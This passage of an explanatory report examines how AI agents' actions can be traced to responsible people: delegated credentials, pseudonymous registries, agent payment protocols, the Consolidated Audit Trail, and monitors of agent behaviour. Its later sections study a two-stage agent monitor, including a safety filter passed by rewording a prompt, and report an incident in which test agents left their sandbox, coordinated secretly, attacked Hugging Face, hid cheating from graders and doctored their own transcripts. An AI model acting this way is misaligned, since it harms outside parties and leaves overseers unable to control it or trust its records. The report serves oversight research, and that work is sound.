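Many agents don't use credentials of this kind. A company may give all its agents one service account or one API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request. Kasselman and colleagues advise against using fixed API keys to identify agents, because the keys carry no identity, work for anyone who copies them and often stay valid for a long time. If forty copies of an agent share a key, the payment provider's records identify the company that owns the account but not copy 118 or the buyer. That may be enough to fine the company, but it is less useful for stopping the right copy or proving what a particular employee intended.

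Another shortcut is to let the agent log in with the buyer's password, but then the site can't tell whether the buyer or the agent placed the order. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an OpenID Foundation white paper (South et al., 2025), recommends that an agent act under its own identity with explicitly delegated authority instead of impersonating its user.

The link between an action and a responsible person can also be lost in transit. Companies often route traffic through intermediate servers that end one encrypted connection and start another, so the receiving site sees the intermediary's identity instead of the agent's. Signing each message separately avoids this problem. On an IETF working group's mailing list, an engineer named Sweeney asked how a delegation chain can stay intact when one step relies on cookies or API keys. If the site at that step accepts a plain key, it can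 pass on the request but has no signed statement of who delegated the task.

The problem is harder when the sub-agent belongs to another organisation. Suppose copy 118 hires a shipping company's agent, which hires a customs broker's agent. The broker has to decide whether to accept a permission signed by the retailer's server, although the two firms may have no agreement and the broker may have no reason to trust that server's key. The IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an individual draft, notes that existing tokens typically give an outsider no built-in way to verify that authority only narrowed at each step, so the outsider often has to rely on the issuing company to enforce that rule.

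*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes the same loss of control more generally. A company that runs every agent in a system can impose one identity scheme on all of them. Companies that share a marketplace have to agree on one, and on the open internet there may be nobody to impose it. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments in which someone could reliably trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it.

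Small losses add up over a long chain. The customs example put the probability of attribution at 0.95. If each of five handovers independently preserved the link with that probability, the link would survive all five about 77% of the time. A principal trying to avoid attribution would lower the odds further by routing the illegal step through the firm with the worst records.

The chain may also lead to the wrong person. A principal can register an agent through a shell company or with a stolen identity, and every signature will still be valid. Arbel and colleagues point out that starting another copy of an agent is far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a company. This is a reason to tie agents to people or companies, which are harder to replace. Agents that nobody registers fall outside the scheme.

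### Pseudonyms and the power to unmask

An identifier that is the same everywhere would help investigators, but it would also let websites combine what they know about the agent's user. Flanagan gives the example of someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits their medical condition and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. Pairwise pseudonymous identifiers are meant to limit this kind of linking. In OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard, each site receives a different identifier for the same user, so two sites that compare records can't tell from the identifiers alone that they dealt with the same person.

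A registry could generate these identifiers for agents with the kind of hash function used in tamper-evident logs:

identifier = H(agent's registration number, counterparty's name, registry's secret)

Supplier A might receive the identifier k4x9 and Supplier B p2m7 for the same agent. The registry has the secret and the registration numbers, so it can recompute the identifiers and find which agent p2m7 refers to, but Supplier B can't.

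Hadfield and colleagues propose a system based on pairwise pseudonymous identifiers. An agent would register with a third-party registry, which would tie it to a responsible legal person. They compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little by itself but can lead to the vehicle's owner. The registry could also hold a profile of the agent, listing the models it uses, the company that provides it, its principal and its permissions. Each counterparty would decide how much to check. A shop selling a $10 item might ignore identity, while a bank might ask for proof of authority before a large transfer.

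The registry, or whoever holds its data, would therefore be able to identify the person behind an agent. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that a neutral third party could hold the sensitive data in escrow and release some or all of it through due process of law if an agent caused harm. They also say that counterparties could trace an agent by sending requests to the registry "as necessary", which sounds like a lower threshold. They don't say who would decide a disputed request or what evidence it would require.

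Arbel and colleagues compare their scheme to a credit card. The shop checks that the card is valid, and the bank keeps the customer's identity private unless legally compelled to disclose it. But the A-corp's owners might have less privacy than a cardholder, because changes of ownership would be on the public record.

The rules for disclosing who is behind an identifier affect the probability of attribution as much as the technology does. If the registry discloses a name only after someone proves harm, it may never disclose the retailer's, because Supplier B was paid and has no complaint, and the environmental rule protects the public in general. A regulator would need the power to request a name when it suspects a violation, even if there is no identified victim. The procedure also has to be cheap enough for small cases. If each request cost $5,000 in lawyers' time, a regulator with a limited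 budget would rarely make one to collect a $2,400 fine.

Giving an agent a different identifier for each counterparty can also hide a pattern of misconduct. If an agent cheats 200 customers out of $50 each, it gains $10,000, but each customer sees only a small loss and an identifier that nobody else has seen. The registry could connect the complaints if it received them and its rules allowed it to compare them. It might have little incentive to do so if deployers paid its fees and could move to a competitor.

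### Standards and drafts in late 2026

The basic technology for delegated credentials is well established. The IETF published OAuth 2.0, a framework for giving software limited access to an account, in 2012. In 2018 it published the current version of TLS, the protocol browsers use to check a website's identity. Neither standard was written with AI agents in mind or requires a company to link an agent to a person. According to Flanagan, participants in a joint session of two working groups at the IETF's 127th meeting in November discussed how loosely OAuth's identifiers have distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it.

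The most developed proposal for agents is the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software, and describes an Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. The system starts with an identifier and a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. Further layers issue, renew and verify credentials, decide what the agent may do, and withdraw access if its behaviour raises concern. Before issuing a credential, the system can check the agent's software and the machine it runs on.

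The draft requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, in a format from the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). The identifier combines the name of a trust domain, typically an organisation's own systems, with the name of the workload. It therefore leads more directly to the deployer than to the principal, whose identity has to come from the delegation record. It also may not distinguish copy 118 from the others, because operators who already use SPIFFE, an established system of this type, often give every copy of a service the same name.

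The WIMSE group adopted Kasselman and colleagues' AIMS draft, according to the draft's status page. Adoption means only that the group has agreed to work on the text, and it doesn't make AIMS a standard. The July version was intended as an informational document, which doesn't set a standard even if the IETF publishes it. Some of the formats it relies on, including one for proving that an agent holds its key, were also drafts.

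Work on tracing delegation across companies is at an earlier stage. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an IETF session on holding agents accountable when they act for users across several services. A related draft, the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), proposes records from which an auditor could reconstruct the path from a user's intention to the final action, including delegations that change along the way. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request in July, but Flanagan reports that an AUDIT session took place at the November meeting. It was a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF uses to explore whether a topic merits a working group, not to adopt standards.

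NIST's work was also at an early stage in February 2026, when its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. The paper asked for comments on a possible project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The non-binding white paper by South and colleagues reviews available tools and lists unsolved problems.

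## Traceable payments and trades

A registry can tie an agent to a responsible person only if someone registers the agent. Payments offer another way to make that link, because laws against money laundering generally require banks to identify their customers. A bank therefore knows who holds an account before any agent pays from it. Many violations also require a payment. A retailer can't buy from a banned supplier without paying it, and most fraudsters want their victims' money. The payment leaves a record with a company that neither the agent nor its deployer controls, the kind of second record Zhao recommends.

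How much a payment record reveals depends on the law in question. If a law bans certain suppliers, an investigator can check payees against a list of them, as banks already do for people under sanctions. But if a company overstates a forecast, its investors' payments look the same as they would if the forecast were honest. Ordinary payment records also rarely show what the buyer bought or whether an agent chose it, though new protocols for purchases by agents supply some of this detail.

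### One purchase under Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. Suppose the retailer's buyer wants packaging for at most $3,000 and won't be available to approve the final order. The purchase then takes six steps.

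1. **The agent drafts the limits.** It writes an open Checkout Mandate, listing acceptable goods and merchants, and an open Payment Mandate, with the budget and the card it may use.
2. **The buyer approves them.** A "trusted surface", a program that must not rely on a language model, displays the limits. The buyer confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the program signs both mandates. They include the agent's public key, so a different agent can't use them.
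3. **The supplier signs an offer.** The agent fills a cart at Supplier B, which signs a checkout listing the goods and the price of $2,800.
4. **The agent commits to the purchase.** It signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate with its own key. Both contain a hash of the supplier's offer, which ties them to this order.
5. **The credential provider checks the payment.** This company, which could be a digital wallet, compares the payment with the buyer's limits and releases a payment token.
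6. **The supplier checks the order and takes payment.** It compares the order with its offer and the buyer's limits. Its payment processor checks the payment, and each of them issues a signed receipt.

The open mandates are unnecessary if the buyer is present, because the buyer approves the finished cart directly. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an agent buys $199 sneakers for an absent user. The user gives the agent permission that lasts an hour, and the agent commits to the purchase 19 seconds after receiving that permission.

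In a dispute, someone recomputes the hashes and checks that the mandates and receipts belong together. The records can then serve as evidence of what each party saw.

| Record | Who signs it | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The trusted surface, for the buyer | The limits the buyer approved | Whether a purchase within those limits is legal |
| Supplier's offer | Supplier B | The goods and price offered | Whether the supplier is certified |
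| Closed Checkout Mandate | The agent, if the buyer is absent | The agent committed to this order | Why it chose this supplier |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The agent, if the buyer is absent | The payee, amount and card | What the goods were |
| Receipts | The supplier and its payment processor | Whether each accepted or rejected the transaction | Whether the goods arrived |

### What the mandates leave open

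Like other delegated credentials, valid mandates don't make a purchase lawful. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) states that a principal's authority never supersedes the law. UCP, a shopping standard that works with AP2, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds, and neither is meant to protect the public.

AP2 could still block some violations. A buyer can restrict an open mandate to named merchants, so a retailer could list only certified suppliers. The credential provider would then refuse to release a token for Supplier B. This check would run in another company's ordinary software, where the purchasing agent couldn't reason its way around it. But the retailer sets its own limits and could leave out the list if it wanted the cheap supplier, so a regulator would have to make the list compulsory for certain purchases.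 The specification would technically allow this, since others can define new kinds of limit.

The payment companies also don't see the goods. They receive only a hash of the supplier's offer, and the specification requires a type of signature that stops them from working out the contents by hashing likely orders. This protects the buyer's privacy, but a bank looking for illegal purchases would see $2,800 going to a chemical supplier and not which chemical was bought. The buyer's agent and the merchant can provide the full Checkout Mandate, but in an illegal sale they may be the parties with the most to hide. AP2 doesn't specify how long they must keep it or how anyone would retrieve it, although its specification notes that automated retrieval would be useful.

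The Payment Mandate also has no field for the payer's name. An investigator would normally get it from the company that issued the card. The proof that a particular person approved the limits can be weaker. In the sneaker example, the permission is signed with a key belonging to the agent's provider, so an investigator would have to rely on the provider's records of who logged in. Riedl and Desai argue that third parties need to know about an agent's principal to decide whether to do business with them. A seller barred from supplying certain customers would therefore need more than a valid mandate.

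Google has donated AP2, which is still being developed, to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards. Version 0.2 added support for purchases made when the user is absent. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is turning AP2 and related work into specifications for payments by agents. AP2's current version doesn't cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another, so a long chain of agents could still lose the link to the buyer.

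### Visa's check on the agent

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant check that Visa has approved an agent. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the agent signs its request to the merchant's website, and the merchant verifies the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* adds that the merchant compares the signature with Visa's registry of approved agents. The agent also sends data on whether it is browsing or buying, whether its user already has an account with the merchant and, optionally, how the user will pay.

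Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* notes that sites used to recognise automated visitors by their declared software and internet address, both of which are easy to fake. The underlying signature method instead ties each signature to a time, and nobody can reuse it. A merchant that keeps the signed request could later show that an approved agent sent it. The protocol's "agent intent" field shows only whether the agent meant to browse or buy, so it's little help in establishing why the retailer wanted Supplier B.

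Visa's registry could be more useful for attribution than for proving a violation, because it would give an authority one company to ask about an unfamiliar agent. However, Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* reported that the first specifications covered only Visa's own network, and that Visa was working with the cryptocurrency company Coinbase on compatibility with x402, a web payment protocol that agents can use with stablecoins.

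### Paying with stablecoins

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer tries to keep equal in value to a currency, usually the dollar. On a public blockchain, anyone can see each transfer's time, amount, and sending and receiving addresses. An address is a string of characters that anyone can create without identifying themselves. If the purchasing agent paid Supplier B in stablecoins, the blockchain would show 2,800 tokens moving between two addresses, but not the retailer's name or what it bought.

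A card issuer knows who its customer is, but an outsider usually needs legal authority to see a card payment. An investigator can see a stablecoin payment at once but may have to work out who made it.

Investigators usually identify who is behind an agent's address by tracing its tokens back to a company that checks identity. Suppose a retailer buys 3,000 tokens from an exchange and moves them to its agent's address. The investigator finds the exchange's address on the ledger and asks the exchange which customer withdrew the tokens. The request will fail if the exchange never checked the customer's identity, or if it is a foreign exchange that ignores the request. An agent that earns stablecoins from other agents may never deal with an exchange.

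For a principal that weighs penalties, the permanent ledger adds a risk because its payment records remain even after the deployer has lawfully deleted its own. Once an investigator links an address to the retailer, every earlier payment from that address becomes evidence against the retailer. Some stablecoin issuers can also freeze the coins at an address, so an authority might be able to block the money before identifying its owner.

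AP2 and stablecoins can work together. AP2's documentation includes sample code for an x402 payment made while the user is absent. The mandates could then supply the record of permission that the ledger lacks. A principal who wants to stay anonymous would have little reason to use mandates.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The closest precedent for recording nearly everything in a field is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades in American shares and options. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, adopted Rule 613, which required exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, to build the database. It covers customer and order information across all markets, from the start of an order through its routing, changes, cancellation or execution (Federal Register, 2026).

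Orders need to be recorded as well as payments because some violations involve orders that never become trades. Suppose a trading agent places 200 orders to buy a stock across five exchanges to make demand look strong. The price rises, the agent sells shares it already owns, and it cancels the 200 orders. Its bank would see only the proceeds of the sale, and each exchange would see only the orders sent to it. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) collects the orders and cancellations from all five exchanges. Because it tracks customers' orders through brokers, it covers the agent's orders even if the agent has no identifier.

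Before the CAT, regulators had to assemble such a history from several sources. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), brokers used to answer requests on questionnaires known as "blue sheets", which became electronic in the late 1980s. Nasdaq-listed shares and options later had separate audit trails. Merging the records was slow and error-prone, partly because some had no fields in common. The CAT gives orders linked identifiers so that regulators can follow one order from broker to broker. The SEC first proposed the system in 2010, and the exchanges didn't report full implementation until July 2024.

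The original plan required the CAT to hold customers' personal details. In 2020 the SEC allowed the exchanges to stop collecting individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of individuals in the United States. In January 2026 it ended the reporting of names, addresses and birth dates for all customers and required the deletion of those already collected. Regulators still have a code for each customer but have to get the name elsewhere, often through electronic blue sheets.

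A single customer code lets regulators connect one customer's trades at several brokers, which a pseudonym that changes with each counterparty does not. Removing names from the database means regulators need an extra step to identify who made a trade, but someone who breaks in can no longer steal a list of investors.

Critics' concerns go beyond theft. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce, quoted in Findknowdo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*, defended people's right to participate in the market "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing". Deleting names doesn't fully meet her objection, since the CAT still records the trades of people nobody suspects. SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* recounts the industry group's years of complaints about privacy and data risks and costs.

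### What it costs and who pays

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the central database would cost $55.8 million a year to run. An SEC order in the Federal Register (2026) puts the first budget for 2025 at about $249 million, more than four times as much. The exchanges cut that budget to $228 million in May 2025 and to $188 million in November, including $122 million for cloud hosting. These figures exclude what brokers spend on their own reporting.

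The SEC blames the overrun mainly on the growth of trading. The 2016 plan projected about 14.6 trillion records a year, and in 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events. Its cloud fees barely changed between 2022 and 2024, at about $135 million, while the number of events grew by 41%, so the cost per million events fell from about $1.25 to $0.88. AI agents that trade or make purchases around the clock could also generate so many events that any audit trail covering them becomes expensive, even if each event is cheap to record.

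Some of the savings come from reducing what the CAT must do. In September 2025 the SEC relaxed requirements on how quickly the CAT must link related orders, how it reprocesses late records, what search tool it offers and how long it stores data. In its March 2026 order approving further cuts, the SEC acknowledged that savings can reduce the CAT's usefulness to regulators.

The industry has also fought over who should pay for the CAT. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that divided costs between the exchanges and the brokers on each side of a trade. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down that approval in July 2025 in *American Securities Association v. SEC*. According to the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), the court held that the SEC had failed to justify letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers and had left actual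 costs out of its economic analysis, but it didn't object to the formula itself. The CAT's operating company stopped sending monthly invoices in November 2025. It later warned that without a workable source of funding there was "significant uncertainty" about whether the system could continue.

In March 2026 the SEC approved a similar formula as a temporary measure. The measure bars any billing of brokers after 31 March 2028. In November the SEC (2026) proposed to repeal Rule 613, take over the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. It said that earlier changes had cut projected annual costs by more than $100 million. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information as now, and only authorised regulatory staff could use it. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control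 of Trade Data* (2026), and existing reporting duties continue in the meantime.

### Evidence that it raised detection

The SEC says that it and the exchanges rely on the CAT to oversee the markets. In a comment letter, FINRA (2026) calls the CAT's role essential, though FINRA has a stake in the matter because an affiliate runs the database under contract. These statements are good evidence that regulators use the CAT, but they don't show how many more violations regulators catch because of it.

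The number of enforcement cases wouldn't settle the question either. It could rise because regulators detect more violations or because traders commit more, and it could fall if the CAT deterred traders. A better test would start with violations that regulators learned about from other sources, such as informants. Researchers could then check what share of these CAT-based surveillance had already flagged, and compare it with the share flagged using the older audit trails.

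## Monitoring: from a stored record to a flagged violation

A log helps detect violations only if a person or a program reads it. The entry for copy 118's $2,800 payment to Supplier B may be complete, signed and anchored, but if nobody opens the log before the deployer lawfully deletes it, the entry does not raise the retailer's chance of a fine.

People can't read most of these records. A single agent that uses several tools may generate dozens of them within seconds (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026, *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*), and a company may run hundreds of agents at once. Fixed rules can be applied to every record with little computation. For example, a program can check whether the recipient of every payment above $1,000 is on a list of certified suppliers. But a rule catches only what its author foresaw, and an agent can sometimes avoid it by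 writing the same command differently. A language model can read an action in context and detect violations that nobody wrote a rule for, but having it read every action is slow and expensive.

### A monitor in two stages

Zhang and colleagues' October 2026 paper combines the two methods. The agent's records go to a separate store that the agent can't edit. They cover its actions and their results, its written reasoning and the data it exchanges with outside services.

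A set of fixed rules, called the gate, checks each action before it takes effect. Some rules look at one action, such as a file edit that contains a certain pattern. Others look for a sequence, such as an agent opening confidential data and then sending something out of the company. Most actions match no rule and go ahead. If an action matches, an audit model reads it along with the task, the rules it matched and the agent's recent records, and labels it benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious label or three suspicious ones flag the run (one agent's attempt at one task). The software then blocks the action, stops the agent and keeps the audit model's explanation as an incident report.

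Another language model tunes the gate. It looks at harmful runs that the monitor missed and harmless runs that it flagged, then proposes new rules and new instructions for the audit model. The system accepts a proposal only if it raises the score

*J* = TPR − FPR − λ × *C*/*C*₀

TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless runs it flags. *C* is the average number of tokens (the short pieces of text by which AI companies usually charge) that the audit uses per run, and *C*₀ is that average before tuning. The researchers set λ, the weight on cost, at 0.1.

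The monitor was tested on recordings of agents doing workplace tasks, taken from OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark. The test set had 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones.

| | Unsafe runs flagged (TPR) | Safe runs flagged (FPR) | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model audits every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
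| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than a full audit and halved the false alarms, but it missed more than a quarter of the unsafe runs. The full audit caught ten of the runs that the gate missed. In five of those, the gate had let the decisive action through. Two of these five involved clicks in a web browser. The benchmark had recorded the clicks by page element number, without the button's text, so no rule could have identified what the agent clicked. In the other five of the ten runs, the audit model received the relevant actions but rated them too leniently.

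The 72.8% also includes cases where the audit model gave no verdict. Its provider's safety filters rejected some requests because the records contained harmful material, and the researchers counted each rejection as a flag. Of the tuned monitor's 59 correct flags, 14 depended solely on these rejections. Without the rejections, the rate would be between 55.6% and 72.8%. The filter accepted one rejected request after the researchers removed the word "silently" from a task about taking screenshots. Counting a rejection as a flag makes sense if the aim is to stop a dangerous agent, but a rejection gives an investigator no explanation of what the agent did wrong.

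Zhang and colleagues also ran two simulated multi-agent systems, where the monitor flagged all 20 attacks and none of the 20 harmless runs. These are small numbers, and the harmless runs included few legitimate actions that looked sensitive. The researchers did not test attackers who know about the monitor and adapt to it, and they leave this for future work.

A monitor that checks actions before they happen can prevent harm, but building a reliable one is still a research problem. The Singapore Consensus, a July 2026 statement of research priorities, includes real-time monitoring of agents, with the ability to intervene (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Deterrence can also work with slower monitoring, because a deployer or regulator can reread a stored log months later with a better model. A principal who weighs penalties therefore has to consider how good monitors will become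 before the log is deleted.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A monitor's true-positive rate doesn't tell an investigator how likely a given flag is to be correct. That also depends on how common violations are. If *r* is the share of runs that contain a violation, then

share of flags that are correct = (*r* × TPR) / (*r* × TPR + (1 − *r*) × FPR)

Suppose a deployer's agents complete a million runs, 100 of which contain a violation. The monitor flags 99% of the runs with violations and 1% of the lawful runs. It therefore flags 99 violations and 9,999 lawful runs, so only about 1% of its 10,098 flags are correct.

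A company could truthfully advertise that this monitor catches 99% of violations, but someone still has to find the 99 real violations among the 10,098 flags. At 15 minutes each, checking every flag would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. If the deployer's staff had time for only 500 flags and picked them at random, they would find about five of the 100 violations, so the probability that a violation leads to a confirmed flag would be about 5%. In the version of the opening customs example with better records and more frequent sanctions, lowering the flagging probability from 0.9 to 0.05 cuts the expected sanction from about $19,000 to about $1,000. The importer gains $10,000 from the false declaration, so making it is profitable again.

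The same effect would be much worse with the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured. More than half of their test runs were unsafe, so 59 of the tuned monitor's 63 flags (94%) were correct. With 100 violations in a million runs, the same rates would give about 73 correct flags and 59,000 false ones, so only about one flag in 800 would be correct. The score *J* isn't suited to this setting either, because it weights a percentage point of TPR and a percentage point of FPR equally. Here, one more point of TPR would catch one more violation, while one more point of FPR would add 9,999 false flags.

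In the million-run example, half the flags would be correct only if the monitor flagged about one lawful run in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, a tester needs about 30,000 lawful runs with no false flags to be 95% confident of a rate that low. With 68 safe runs, even a test with no false flags would not have ruled out a false-positive rate of about 4%. The rate can also change with the work that agents do. The tuned monitor flagged 24.2% of the safe runs in a different set, which Zhang and colleagues used to validate it. A claim of near-certain detection therefore means little without the false-positive rate, the number of lawful runs used to measure it, and some reason to think those runs resemble the deployer's own.

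A second check can raise the share of flags that are correct. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones. About 89 violations and 100 lawful runs would remain, so nearly half the confirmed flags would be correct. This assumes that the reviewer and the monitor make unrelated mistakes. If both are language models that wrongly flag the same lawful behaviour, the second check removes far fewer false flags.

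Grouping flags by principal may help more. At a false-flag rate of 1%, an honest importer who files 100 declarations would get one false flag on average, while an importer whose 100 declarations are all false would get 99. An authority that checked the importers with the most flags first would find the one with 99 flags almost immediately. But it would need identifiers that link each importer's declarations, and an importer with only one false declaration would still be hard to find. An honest importer with an unusual business might also trigger the same mistaken rule every time.

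### Why illegality is harder to flag than a broken rule

A monitor can easily check the company's purchasing rule because the rule depends on an amount and a supplier's certification, and a program can look up both. It is harder to check whether an action is illegal, because that often depends on facts that aren't in the log or on a judgement that lawyers would dispute.

Consent is a common example. Suppose an agent logs in to a client's server and copies a customer list. This is routine work if the client asked for the copy, but it may be a crime if the client had forbidden it. The agent's commands could be identical in both cases, and the permission may be in a contract or a phone call that the monitor can't access.

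The trading agent that cancelled 200 orders raises a similar problem about purpose. Traders lawfully cancel large numbers of orders as prices change, but American law on futures trading prohibits placing an order with the intent to cancel it before execution. The same pattern of orders may therefore be lawful or unlawful, depending on the intent. The agent's written reasoning might show whether it planned to cancel, if the log includes that reasoning and the reasoning reflects what the agent was doing.

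The answer can also depend on where people are. If an agent records a phone call, US federal law generally requires the consent of only one participant, but California requires everyone's consent for confidential calls. A monitor would need each participant's location, which a mobile number doesn't establish.

Sometimes the legal standard is unsettled. If an agent copies passages from news articles into a client's research database, the copying may or may not be fair use, an American exception to copyright that courts apply by weighing several factors. Two competent lawyers could read the complete log and disagree. If lawyers would disagree about one case in ten, nobody can show that a monitor gets 99% of cases right, because a tenth of the cases have no agreed answer to check against.

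Zhang and colleagues had a simpler task. They labelled a run unsafe if a program found a harmful outcome and a language model independently judged that the agent had completed an unsafe action, and safe if both methods found it safe. They excluded runs on which the methods disagreed. This gave them reliable labels but removed many of the borderline cases that a monitor for illegality would have to handle.

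A deployer can avoid some of these difficulties by having the monitor flag facts that raise a legal question, such as a recorded call with no consent in the log, and leaving the question to a person. The monitor could also mark a case "undecidable", as Zhao suggests for auditors. Both options give human reviewers more work. Technical rules are also easier to evade than the laws they stand in for. If the monitor checks only payments above $1,000, an agent that weighs penalties could split the $2,800 purchase into three orders. A rule that adds up payments to the same supplier would catch this, but someone has to anticipate the tactic to write that rule.

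### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

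The table combines dates from both companies. OpenAI's come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that they don't need to stop the run. |
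| 5 July | After an outage, another alert leads staff to discover that agents have taken control of a shared software store. They take it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 9–13 July | The attack takes place, by Hugging Face's dates. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
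| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role. |

OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged the agents two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The people who received the alert identified the right test but underestimated what was happening. Even on 5 July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise that the message board existed or that communication between agents mattered. A monitor that flagged every violation wouldn't have corrected that judgement.

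The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' later activity against OpenAI itself, and that activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that on 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) had already written in July that if OpenAI was fully unaware of its agents' activities, its ability to monitor them was in doubt.

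Hugging Face detected the attack while it was under way or very soon afterwards. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts the company's security signals, and that a combination of those signals exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face could have detected the attack sooner. According to the technology company noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face later reported that several of its security systems had produced signals but nobody had connected them or raised their priority in time. The attackers had also spread through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

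Hugging Face knew about the attack but not who was behind it. The agents had used other people's accounts and public services, and nothing identified the agents as OpenAI's. The two companies made the connection by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies made the connection nine days after the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems began. It might have taken much longer if OpenAI had been less willing to share what it found.

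### What investigators could reconstruct

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, mostly failed attempts, from logs on an outside system that the agents had used. Its timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), groups them into about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face used language models to analyse the records and says this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands, the same difficulty Zhang and colleagues met. Hugging Face then switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

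OpenAI had more detailed records, including the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. After the incident, it searched millions of past runs and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased during training. In some runs, agents had tried to hide their cheating from the automated grader and had written about it openly in their reasoning. OpenAI says it had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring more on agents writing code inside the company than on research runs like these. Much of the evidence was therefore stored before the attack, in records that OpenAI wasn't monitoring closely.

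Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts didn't give a time for each action, so the investigators had to estimate it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for one chart. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have noticed any.

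Some of the records were also false. The agents wrongly believed that the grader would read their transcripts to check how they had solved each task, and they researched ways to alter them. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made some of its commands look like different ones. Every case the investigators found was small and easy to spot, but they note that better tampering might be invisible. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two reports may describe different copies of the record, but Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's when they wrote theirs, so they don't address the difference.

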